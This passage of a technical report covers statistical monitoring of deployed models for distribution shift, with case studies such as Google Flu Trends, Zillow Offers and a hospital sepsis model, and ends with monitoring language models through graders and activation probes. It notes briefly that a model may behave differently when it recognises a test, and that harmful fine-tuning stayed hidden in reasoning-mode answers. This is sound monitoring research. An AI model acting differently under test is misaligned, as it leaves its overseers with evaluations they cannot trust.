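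Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem. Earlier versions of the paper stated that the weighted p-values were independent for any data distribution. A review of the theory with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 5 revealed a gap, and they constructed a counterexample with only three observations. In it, a bettor who has seen the second p-value can gain 8.3% on average by betting on the third, even though the assumed distribution is correct, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. The corrected theorem allows a new case to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Independent cases meet this condition, so the experimental results remain valid, but cases from a chatbot whose users rephrase a question after a bad answer may not.

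A further caveat, which matters more in practice, is that once reweighting starts, WATCH compares all new cases with the same fixed set of earlier ones. If errors in that set are unusually small by chance, every later case looks slightly too strange, and wealth can grow although nothing has changed. The 1% guarantee therefore holds exactly only if the fixed set perfectly represents the old distribution. Drawing new comparison cases each time would also restore the guarantee, but that takes far more labelled data.

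### Monitoring calibration

Some models output a probability distribution instead of a single prediction. Such a model can become overconfident without making larger errors, so a monitor that tracks only errors may miss the change. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) introduces PITMonitor, which applies the betting approach to *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For each outcome y, it computes

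U = F(y)

where F(y) is the probability that the model gave to outcomes of y or less. If a model forecasts demand of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and actual demand is 110, U is 0.84. For a well-calibrated model, U is uniform between 0 and 1. If the forecasts become too narrow, more values of U fall near 0 and 1.

PITMonitor ranks each new U among all values so far, converts the rank into a p-value and bets on the ranges where earlier p-values were most common. It checks whether the distribution of U is stable, not whether it is uniform, so a model that was always badly calibrated causes no alarm. Because the change could start at any case τ, the monitor splits its starting wealth across all possible starts, giving case τ a share of 1/[τ(τ + 1)]. Raising an alarm when total wealth reaches 20 keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

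Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change began and 2,500 after. The main baseline was ADWIN, a standard detector that compares the averages of older and newer data within an adjustable window.

| Detector | False alarm before the change | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that starts in a small region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
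| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

Each detector found the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was faster in all three settings and had fewer false alarms, so the argument for PITMonitor depends on its lifetime guarantee and its sensitivity to calibration. PITMonitor also estimates when the change began, with an average error of 1.2 cases for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones.

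Its share for a start at case 2,500 is only about one in 6.3 million, so bets from that start alone must multiply their stake by about 125 million to trigger an alarm. The evidence also fades as new values join the ranking and gradually come to look normal. PITMonitor may therefore miss a small change altogether after a long stable period. Like WATCH, it can raise an alarm about an improvement, and it needs an outcome for every case it uses.

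### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

If only some cases get labels, a second model can guess the rest. The guesses may be wrong, but a small number of true labels is enough to correct their average error. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk at each time step as

Risk = η × (average guessed loss, unlabelled cases) + (average true loss − η × average guessed loss, labelled cases)

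where η controls how much the estimate relies on the guesses. Suppose η is 1 and the second model's guesses imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, they imply 14%, but the true rate is 20%. The estimate is then 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%.

The estimate is correct on average however bad the second model is, because the last term removes its bias. Good guesses make the estimate more precise. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases and the best choice of η, its variance is

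(variance with true labels alone) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between true and guessed losses. With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.5 is worth about 30% more true labels, and a correlation of 0.9 about four times as many. Zhang and colleagues estimate the best η from earlier steps only, then use the resulting risk estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with the same kind of lifetime guarantee.

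The experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and allowed a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the first experiment, noise gradually degraded the images that a classifier received. The average risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with step 800 for true labels alone. In the second, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200. The average risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

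In the second experiment, the alarm came sooner when the second model was stronger. It came at step 509 on average when the weakest of five language models guessed the labels, and at step 450 when the strongest, GPT-4.1, did. Newer models might save more time if their guesses track the true labels more closely.

The method helps when labels are few, but less when they are late, because it needs true labels for a random sample of every step. If those take a month, the operator can combine today's guesses with last month's correction, but this assumes that the second model's bias has stayed the same, and a change of regime may well alter that bias too.

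### Estimating errors without labels

Methods that use no new labels have to assume more. One common approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, its estimated accuracy is 90%. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, this estimate becomes biased when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and it usually overstates the model's accuracy.

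Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, instead train a second model, an *error estimator*, to predict the first model's errors from its inputs. The method works as follows:

1. Train the error estimator on labelled cases from before deployment.
2. On other labelled cases, choose one cutoff for large true errors and another for large estimated errors. At most 20% of the cases above the second cutoff may have small true errors, and subject to that limit, the cutoffs should catch as many large errors as possible.
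3. After deployment, flag every case above the cutoff for estimated errors.
4. Raise an alarm when the share of flagged cases has risen by more than chance and the tolerance can explain.

The estimator only has to separate large errors from small ones, so it doesn't need to predict the size of each error well. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases don't become more common after deployment. That assumption held in only about half of Amoukou and colleagues' tests, but in the other half the increase was usually below one percentage point.

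The method was tested on thousands of artificial shifts across four datasets. Each shift was made by thinning out or removing a group from the first model's training data and bringing it back after deployment. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied directly to the estimated errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

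Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income on 2014 data from individual US states, then applied each model to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. Only 2% of the alarms were false, but the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that a model still worked.

### Errors from a feature that was irrelevant before

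An error estimator can learn only from errors that occurred in the old regime. In the linear example, where a previously irrelevant feature causes new errors, the estimator is a decision tree that receives both x and z and predicts the squared error. The third row assumes that the proxy already disagreed with x in 2% of the old cases and that the model still predicted 2z.

| Case | Average squared error, before and after | Estimator's average after the change | Alarm? |
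|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted feature | 1, then 10 | 1 | No |
| Proxy that never failed before | 1, then 9 | 1 | No |
| Proxy that failed in 2% of old cases | 1.3, then 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Dormant feature | 1, then 10 | 1 | No |

The estimator misses the omitted feature, as every label-free signal does, even though the assumption behind the false-alarm guarantee holds. (Some flagged cases that used to have small errors now have large ones, so wrongly flagged cases become rarer.)

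The dormant feature never varied in training, so the tree did not split on it. The broken proxy produces combinations of x and z that the tree has never seen, and the tree predicts the same low error for them as for all other cases. A neural network might predict a high error for them, but only by luck. If the proxy had already failed occasionally, the estimator could learn that cases in which x and z differ have an average squared error of 17. The share of these cases rises from 2% to half, which is easy to detect.

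Amoukou and colleagues' successes resemble this third row. In one test, a classifier of celebrity photographs did poorly on blond men, who were rare in its training data. The error estimator learned from separate labelled photographs, which apparently still included some blond men, and the alarm came when more blond men began to appear. The tests on tabular data also thinned only the first model's training data. These experiments show that an estimator can detect when a known weakness grows, but they don't test a weakness that never appeared in the labelled data.

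Methods that compare several models can cover part of this gap. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, which checks for unusual disagreement between models and has guarantees under certain assumptions. In the linear example, many models fit the old data equally well because a dormant feature's coefficient can take any value. Their predictions start to differ once the feature varies. Similarly, models that rely on x disagree with models that rely on z once the proxy breaks.

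However, disagreement doesn't show that the deployed model is wrong. When Amoukou and colleagues tested Detectron, an earlier method of this type, it detected 96% to 98% of harmful shifts on the larger samples, but about 60% of its alarms were false. An omitted feature may also cause no disagreement, because every model that fitted the old data well may have ignored it.

A small random sample of true labels covers all of these situations. The simple bet from the start of the section needs about 13 labels to detect the omitted feature, so if the operator labels 1% of traffic, detection takes about 1,300 cases plus the wait for the labels. The operator can label suspicious cases more often, provided that every case has some chance of being selected and each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance. For example, if flagged cases have a 10% chance of selection and the rest have a 0.5%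 chance, a label on an unflagged case should count 20 times as much as one on a flagged case.

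## What forecasting failures show about detection

Most of the detection delays reported so far come from formulas, simulations and planted changes. Five well-documented forecasting failures are a rougher test. For each, we can ask which heuristic failed, which feature began to matter, what data could have revealed it, who noticed, and how late.

| Failure | Heuristic | Feature that began to matter | When labels arrive | Who noticed |
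|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading index of the US economy, 1990 | Certain interest rates move apart before a recession | Consumer confidence, supply of Treasury bills | After six months | Its designers, within a year |
| Zillow's home-buying business, 2021 | A model predicts what a house will fetch months later | Unclear | When the house sells | The company, after buying thousands of homes |
| Google Flu Trends, 2009 and 2011–13 | Certain web searches rise and fall with flu | The season in 2009, later probably Google's own search page | After about two weeks | Outsiders, 18 months into the second failure |
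| Sahm rule, 2024 | Unemployment rises because employers need fewer workers | Growth in the number of people looking for work | After months or years | Economists, within days |
| Hospital sepsis model, 2020 | Fever points to bacterial sepsis | COVID-19 | After diagnosis | Nurses, within four weeks |

### Forecasts whose outcomes came too late

Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, examined the failure of their own model. From May 1989 the two economists had published a monthly estimate of the probability that the United States would be in recession six months later. They had fitted the model to data from 1959 to September 1988, using seven leading indicators from a shortlist of 55. One was the paper–bill spread, the gap between the interest rates on commercial paper (short-term company debt) and on Treasury bills. Another was the gap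 between ten-year and one-year Treasury yields. Both had given clear warnings before earlier recessions, but not in 1990:

| Last month before the recession | Paper–bill spread a month earlier | Ten-year minus one-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | 1.60 | −0.61 |
| January 1980 | 0.96 | −1.59 |
| July 1981 | 1.13 | −1.39 |
| July 1990 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

All figures are in percentage points. (The yield gap is from a month earlier too, except in the last row, where it is from July 1990 itself.)

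In July 1990 the model put the probability of a recession six months later at 3%. In August it forecast that economic activity would grow at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but activity fell at a rate of 7.3%.

Monitoring the model's errors would have given little warning of the recession. From October 1988 to April 1990, the typical error of the growth forecasts was 1.35 percentage points, less than half the 2.89 points in the training data. The forecast made in June 1990 was the first to miss by more than twice the training error. It predicted growth of 1.5%, but the actual result was a fall of 4.7%. Because that forecast covered the six months to December, nobody could compute its error until early 1991, and the recession ended that March. Even a detector that raised an alarm after a single large error would have done so only a few weeks before the recession ended.

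The same model was much better at recognising a recession than at predicting one. Its estimated probability that the economy was already in recession rose to 28% with the October 1990 data and 80% with the November data. The official announcement of the recession did not come until April 1991. Hamilton concludes that the model's record would have looked pretty good if Stock and Watson had emphasised recognition over forecasting.

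Stock and Watson's tests on data up to 1988 did not reveal the missing features. They had checked whether other indicators predicted the model's errors, much like regressing residuals on an omitted feature. None of the indicators that people later connected with the 1990 downturn, such as consumer expectations and oil prices, would have improved the model significantly. The same tests on data from October 1988 onwards singled out many variables, including share prices and job advertisements. Stock and Watson point out that this is not much of an achievement, because errors that large are easy to explain in part.

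They also compared 45 indicators and found that almost all had done badly. Then they tried all 16,383 combinations of up to seven indicators from a list of 15 that left out interest rates and exchange rates and included some that had done well in 1990. A model with the best combination would have put the probability of a recession at between 84% and 92% in each month from July to October 1990, but would have given hardly any warning of the recessions of 1969 and 1974.

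By the next recession, in 2001, Stock and Watson were publishing two leading indexes, the original and one without interest rates. According to Hamilton, the original index's recession probability peaked at 35%, while the other's stayed below 20% all year. Interest rates, which had failed as a predictor in 1990, were thus more useful in 2001 than the indicators that replaced them.

Explaining the failure took longer than noticing it. In a later paper, *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?*, Stock and Watson attribute the 1990 recession mainly to a sharp fall in consumption after Iraq invaded Kuwait and oil prices jumped. Earlier recessions had mostly followed tight monetary policy, which also widens the paper–bill spread. In this report's terms, the spread was a proxy for tight money, and consumer confidence was an omitted feature.

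*Indicator Properties of the Paper–Bill Spread* (Friedman and Kuttner, 1998) adds a second cause. Investors do not treat paper and bills as interchangeable, so the spread also depends on how much of each is on the market. The stock of Treasury bills fell in 1987 as the government borrowed less, and foreign central banks bought more of them to support the dollar. Subtracting foreign official holdings from Friedman and Kuttner's totals leaves $264 billion of bills for other investors at the end of 1986, $179 billion at the end of 1988 and $280 billion at the end of 1990. The spread was wide from mid-1987 to mid-1989, when no recession came, and narrow in early 1990, when one was close. The quantities of paper and bills were public throughout, so an operator could have logged them. But the explanation was published eight years after the failure, and an operator in 1989 would have had no particular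 reason to watch the supply of bills rather than dozens of other series.

Zillow, an American property website, had a similar problem with late labels but could limit its exposure. From 2018, its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, so each purchase depended on a forecast of the resale price. In the third quarter of 2021, the company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It decided to close the business, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

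Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032. It was therefore getting labels, in the form of resale prices, for less than a third as many homes as it was buying. If each home takes six months to resell, a company buying at that pace acquires about 19,000 homes before it learns the first resale price. It can learn sooner from the sale prices of similar homes nearby, and Zillow based its write-down on revised estimates, not completed sales. But even that evidence can make the forecasts look too accurate, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the forecasts for the homes a company buys will be worse than those for all the homes it valued.

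The write-down averages about $31,000 per home across all 9,680 purchases. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the company was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. The average overpayment was therefore roughly 8%. An error of that size would be tolerable in a website's free price estimate, but it is ruinous for a trader with thin margins.

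The size of the loss also depended on decisions unrelated to the model. Zillow chose how fast to grow, how much margin to leave for error and how many homes to buy before it had the staff to renovate them. *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (National Mortgage Professional, 2021) reports that the company stopped signing new contracts in October and blamed a renovation backlog. A backlog makes forecasting harder because a home that waits longer for resale needs a forecast further ahead. By the time Zillow recognised the problem, it could no longer avoid much of the damage, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

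Barton blamed unpredictability, which is a different problem from forecasts that are too high on average. A trader can correct a known bias by offering less, but large random errors require more capital or fewer purchases. Barton also said that further growth would make earnings and the balance sheet too volatile, and ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* lists the need for capital as a separate reason for the closure. The write-down is good evidence that the forecasts were too high that summer. The closure is weaker evidence about the model, because a company with more capital or a smaller operation might have kept the same model and adjusted its offers.

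### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate what share of visits to doctors in the United States were for flu-like illness, had labels soon enough to check its estimates. The labels came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which measures the same share from doctors' reports, with a delay of about two weeks. To build the first version, engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance or because they follow the seasons. The engineers removed some obvious cases by hand, such as searches about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter.

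In 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic outside the usual season, and the system missed it completely because it had partly been detecting winter. This is the broken proxy from the linear example, with flu as x and winter as z.

Google updated the model that year, but it failed again, more slowly. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Its estimates for the 2011–12 season were more than 50% too high. The problem became widely known only in February 2013, when the journal Nature reported that the estimates were more than double the CDC's.

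The most likely cause is that Google changed its search page. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches even if flu cases did not rise. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Alarming news coverage may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it cannot explain two years of overestimates, and earlier flu scares had not caused similar errors. If the search page was responsible, the model omitted a feature that Google had documented in its release notes.

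How soon could a simple detector have found the problem? Suppose that a working model is too high in half of all weeks and too low in the other half, and that the operator runs a CUSUM on the sign of the weekly error. After the change the model is too high in 100/108 = 92.6% of weeks. Each overestimate adds ln(0.926/0.5) = 0.62 to the score and each underestimate subtracts 1.91, so the average evidence per week is

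D = 0.926 × 0.62 − 0.074 × 1.91 = 0.43

A threshold of ln 520 ≈ 6.25 guarantees a false-alarm rate of no more than one in ten years (520 weeks). The delay is then 6.25/0.43 ≈ 15 weeks. Allowing two more weeks for the CDC's data, the alarm would have come in mid-December 2011, about 14 months before the report in Nature.

This estimate is too optimistic, mainly because the errors were not independent. One week's error helped to predict the next, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year. Suppose a working model's error keeps the same sign from one week to the next with probability s. The simple CUSUM raises an alarm after eleven overestimates in a row, which a working model very rarely produces if s is 50% but often produces if s is 90%. The operator can fix this by comparing the probabilities of each sign given the previous one, but detection then takes longer.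 The last column of the table assumes that successive signs are as strongly correlated after the change as before it.

| Chance that the sign repeats (s) | Average time between false alarms, simple CUSUM | Delay of the corrected CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 years | 15 weeks |
| 75% | 2 years | 38 weeks |
| 90% | 9 months | 106 weeks |

At 75%, the corrected detector would have raised the alarm in late May 2012, still nine months before the report in Nature. At 90%, it would have needed almost the whole 108 weeks, and the Nature report would have come first. A strongly seasonal error would cause even more trouble for the simple CUSUM, which would raise an alarm every year if a working model overestimated all winter and underestimated all summer.

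The calculation also benefits from hindsight. We know that the errors were nearly all in one direction, so we can use their sign as the statistic and design for a rate of 92.6%. An operator in 2011 might have designed the detector for a rise to 75%, which would have increased the delay from 15 weeks to 19. If the operator had also monitored 20 different statistics without knowing which would matter, the threshold would have risen by ln 20 = 3.0 and the delay to about 29 weeks. The starting date also depends on hindsight, since the 108 weeks begin roughly where the run of overestimates does.

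With all these corrections, a fair guess is that a competent monitor would have detected the problem after six months to a year, unless the errors were extremely persistent. Detection would still have been useful then, because only one whole flu season had passed by the summer of 2012 and the worst overestimates came in the next.

Comparing Google's estimates with a simple forecast would have revealed the problem without a detector. CDC figures that were three weeks old predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did. Over the period of the second failure, Google's average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a model that used only past CDC figures and the season. A model that combined both sources and used Google's most recent known errors to correct for the growing bias had an average error of 0.23. The searches still contained useful information, but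 Google published estimates based on them without regular correction.

### Alarms that needed outside knowledge

The Sahm rule is a change detector that gave a false alarm in 2024. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for government stimulus payments. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. The rise reached 0.53 points in the July 2024 data, but no recession followed.

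Since Sahm proposed the rule, it has given one correct signal, in 2020, and one false alarm. Its record since 1960 had looked excellent, but eight of the nine recessions in that period happened before the rule was proposed, so they show mainly that it fits the past. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) notes that the rule gave a signal by the fourth month of all nine recessions. In two of those cases it also gave a signal before the recession began, and in November 1976 it gave one with no recession at all.

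The rule uses the unemployment rate as a proxy for falling demand for workers, but the rate also rises when more people start looking for work. Both were happening in 2024. Confino (2024) reports in *Top economist* that net immigration rose from 2.6 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023, and quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who attributed the rise in unemployment to immigration, not job cuts. Sahm herself wrote within days of the signal that the rule does not distinguish between the two causes and can look too ominous when the labour force is growing quickly.

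Slok's explanation was too simple. The Congressional Research Service found that people who had lost jobs accounted for almost two-thirds of the past year's increase in unemployment, and people entering or re-entering the labour force for about one-third. If lost jobs accounted for two-thirds of the 0.53 points, they contributed about 0.35 points, well below the threshold. But a rule based only on job losers would need a lower threshold, since new entrants may have added to unemployment in earlier recessions too.

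Monitoring the rule's errors would not have helped. Recessions come only about once in seven years, their official announcements come late, and a false alarm never gets an official label because there is no recession to announce. The useful evidence came from other existing series, which showed flat layoffs, continued employment growth, and second-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 2.8%. People who knew about these series could judge the alarm within a week.

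They could not be certain, however. Sahm thought the risk of recession had increased, even though she did not believe one had started. A good argument for ignoring an alarm can also be wrong. In August 2006 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell below the yield on three-month bills, a common warning of recession. Hamilton recalls that many observers considered the warning weaker than usual because interest rates were low overall. A model by the economist Jonathan Wright that took the level of rates into account never put the probability of a recession within a year above 50%. In August 2008 its estimate was 10%, although a recession had begun in December 2007 and was about to enter its worst months.

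People did best in the fifth case. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital had to switch the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. COVID-19 causes fever without bacterial sepsis, so the old relation between fever and bacterial sepsis no longer held. The hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of the letter's authors chaired, made the decision.

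Because the disease was new, the feature that mattered could not have been in the training data, and no amount of logging before 2020 would have provided reference cases. Sepsis labels were also a poor basis for an alarm. Finlayson and colleagues note that competing guidelines define sepsis differently and that hospitals record more of it when insurers pay more for it. But staff knew that their wards were filling with patients who had a new illness.

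Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, provide numbers to compare with the nurses' judgement. Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses had complained that there were too many. Across 24 hospitals in four health systems, the alerts changed as follows:

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
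|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| First | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |

In the eight weeks before, the weekly share of patients with an alert had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. A monitor set to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 10.3%, would have done so at the end of the second week. With a threshold of four standard deviations, or 10.8%, it would have raised the alarm at the end of the third. So a simple monitor of the model's outputs might have raised an alarm a week or two before the hospital's decision, without any labels.

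That advantage depends on the choice of statistic. Hospitals were cancelling routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the share with an alert would have risen even if the model had worked perfectly. The number of alerts per day is less affected by empty beds. It was 1,042 in the third week, just below its limit of three standard deviations (1,047), and passed that limit only in the fourth week, so monitoring it would have been no faster than relying on the nurses. The data also pool 24 hospitals, and figures from a single hospital are noisier. In the smaller hospitals, the share of patients with alerts did not change in a consistent direction.

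More importantly, the hospital could not have learned from either monitor whether the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that there may have been more alerts partly because patients were sicker. They add that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that the usual response to a sepsis alert, which assumes a bacterial infection, may not suit patients with COVID-19. The nurses could see the patients who triggered the alerts, so their complaints were evidence about the alerts' quality and usefulness as well as their number, though less systematic evidence than a study of accuracy.

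### Why some failures were easier to detect

Only Google Flu Trends had labels that arrived quickly and often enough for a change-point detector on the errors to work well. Its failure lasted so long because nobody acted on public data. Faster labels would have helped both Zillow and Stock and Watson much more than a better detector. Stock and Watson could not get them, because nobody can check a six-month forecast until six months have passed. Zillow could have bought fewer homes until sales had tested more of its forecasts.

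Only the sepsis model failed because of a feature that nobody could have recorded. Consumer expectations, the supply of Treasury bills and the reasons for unemployment were all in published statistics, and Google knew about the changes to its own search page. The difficulty was knowing in advance which of thousands of recorded features would matter. It is still unclear which feature was responsible for Zillow's failure. The housing market was unusually volatile during the pandemic, but that doesn't identify what the model lacked.

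Outside knowledge gave the earliest warning when it concerned the mechanism behind a heuristic. Sahm knew why unemployment usually signals a recession, so she also knew when it might not. Stock and Watson had heard a similar warning before their model failed. In a comment printed with their analysis, the econometrician Kenneth Wallis recalls that in 1989 Christopher Sims questioned the new index's heavy dependence on interest rates, which were the basis for three of its seven indicators. No statistical test gave this warning at the time. Sims was right about where the model was vulnerable, but nobody could tell from his warning when it would fail, and dropping those indicators would have made the model worse in several other recessions.

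An operator can use such warnings without acting on them immediately. For each important feature, someone who understands the field can write down why it should predict the outcome and what would break the connection. For the paper–bill spread, the possible causes of a break would include a recession without tight money and a large change in the supply of bills. The operator then knows which other series to log and which to check first when an alarm goes off. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a similar approach for hospitals, with a checklist of changes in technology, patients and behaviour, and an easy way for clinicians to report a model that no longer makes sense.

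### Famous failures are a selected sample

These five cases can show how a failure happens and what evidence was available, but not how often failures happen or how long detection usually takes. A failure that a monitor catches on the second day does little harm, and hardly anyone writes about it. Suppose 1,000 deployed models each have one harmful change, monitors catch 950 of the changes quickly, and five of the other 50 become famous. Every famous case is then a late detection, even though the monitors caught 95% of the changes quickly. Monitors can also look better than they are. If another 500 models failed and nobody ever noticed, the monitors did much worse than the cases they caught would suggest.

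Failures are also more likely to become famous when they have a good explanation. Google's search page, immigration and a pandemic are easy to understand as causes, and each makes it seem obvious which feature someone should have watched. Failures with no clear cause, or with several small ones, rarely become standard examples. Zillow's case is famous because of the size of the loss, although its responsible feature is the hardest of the four to name.

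Some of the evidence is less affected by this selection because it includes cases in which nothing went wrong. Stock and Watson committed to publishing a forecast every month before they knew how well it would do, so their record includes the 19 good months as well as the failure. Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals, including those where little changed, not only the one that switched its model off. Neither sample is large, and Stock and Watson's covers only one recession.

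An operator can collect the same kind of evidence by logging every alarm and every known change in conditions, harmful or not, with the date someone first noticed each one. Periodic checks on a random sample of models that have raised no alarm would reveal some of the failures the monitors miss. After a few years, the log would be a better guide to the operator's own detection delays than famous cases are.

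## Monitoring language models and agents

Language models are harder to monitor than models that forecast delivery times, because a forecast can be compared with the actual time a day later, while usually nobody records whether a language model's text was any good. It is also harder to list the features that could begin to matter, which include wording, language, date, topic, conversation length and available tools. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a change may start in the prompts (the text users send), in the model, in the documents or tools it draws on, or in its rules for refusing requests.

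Conversation length is one feature that a test can easily leave out. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labelled 4,338 turns by a voice assistant for older adults, looking for "drift" in the assistant's function, boundaries or process. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of drifting turns rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. In sessions about the user's past, it never exceeded 6%. Length may not be the cause, since the later part of a session deals with different things from the earlier part. Whatever the cause, a test made up of single questions could not have revealed the problem.

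### Turning text into numbers

The simplest method is to send the same test prompts every day and have a grader, usually another language model, mark each answer pass or fail. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends starting with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent change is only noise. In a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, the same version contradicted itself 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so test results can be a poor baseline for its behaviour in deployment.

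The operator can also grade a random sample of live conversations. The sample reflects what users actually ask, but grading it requires permission to read the conversations and a few human labels to check the grader.

An operator with access to the model's weights can measure its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Kaplan describes Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) as directions in the space of these activations that separate answers showing a certain trait from answers that don't. If v is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the average activation over an answer, a CUSUM can monitor the score h · v. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a similar score to follow Qwen 3 32B through simulated conversations. The model stayed close to its usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about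 therapy or philosophy.

A model's activations can show a change that doesn't appear in its answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. As the harmful share grew, the activation scores moved steadily, and the answers got steadily worse when reasoning was switched off. When reasoning was on, the answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. An operator who tested the model with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money would have had no warning. The study covers only two small models that Kaplan damaged on purpose, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

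If the model chooses from a list of options, its probabilities provide further signals. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) records signals such as the margin between the two most likely options and the distance between the input's activations and those of reference inputs, and feeds them to a CUSUM. These signals need no grader but, like all label-free signals, they miss an omitted feature.

### How long a fixed set of prompts takes

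Suppose an operator sends 200 fixed prompts a day, and a change lowers the pass rate from 90% to 87%. The operator accepts one false alarm a year, so the average run length is 365 × 200 = 73,000 answers. The failure rate rises from 10% to 13%, which gives

D = 0.13 × ln(0.13/0.10) + 0.87 × ln(0.87/0.90) = 0.0046

The delay is ln(73,000)/0.0046 ≈ 2,430 answers, or about 12 days. Tuning the threshold by simulation would reduce this to about 5 days.

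Both figures assume that every answer is independent evidence, which is rarely true. Kaplan asks most questions in six different wordings but counts each question only once in the statistics, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. Suppose the operator draws new questions every day, also in six wordings each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the daily pass rate is then 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 times as large, so the 12 days become 30. The real correction may be larger, since Kaplan cites an estimate that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true variance is roughly three to six times the reported variance.

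Using the same prompts every day causes a different problem, because the set may happen to show little of the change. Suppose that, of all possible prompts, the change makes the model fail 5% that it used to pass and pass 2% that it used to fail. A set of 200 prompts then has a net loss of six passes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7. In about a quarter of sets the net loss is three or fewer, and the score of a CUSUM designed for a failure rate of 13% hardly rises or even falls. More days of testing don't help, because they repeat the same prompts.

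The operator can learn more from repeated prompts by comparing each prompt's results with its earlier ones. In this example, 14 of the 200 results change on average, though a model that contradicts itself as often as those in the 2023 comparison would produce between 6 and 14 changes a day by chance. Real changes persist from day to day, so repeating the prompts for a few days should separate them from chance changes. Regularly replacing part of the set also helps, because the new prompts cover tasks that the old ones missed.

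The grader's mistakes add to the delay. Kaplan argues that they largely cancel out if the same grader marks the answers before and after a change. Although mistakes made at a constant rate do not create a false difference, they make a real difference look smaller. If the grader fails 5% of good answers and passes 10% of bad ones, the measured pass rate falls only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and the delay rises from 12 days to 21. Upgrading the grader would be worse, since the upgrade could look like a change in the model.

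### Changed users or a changed model

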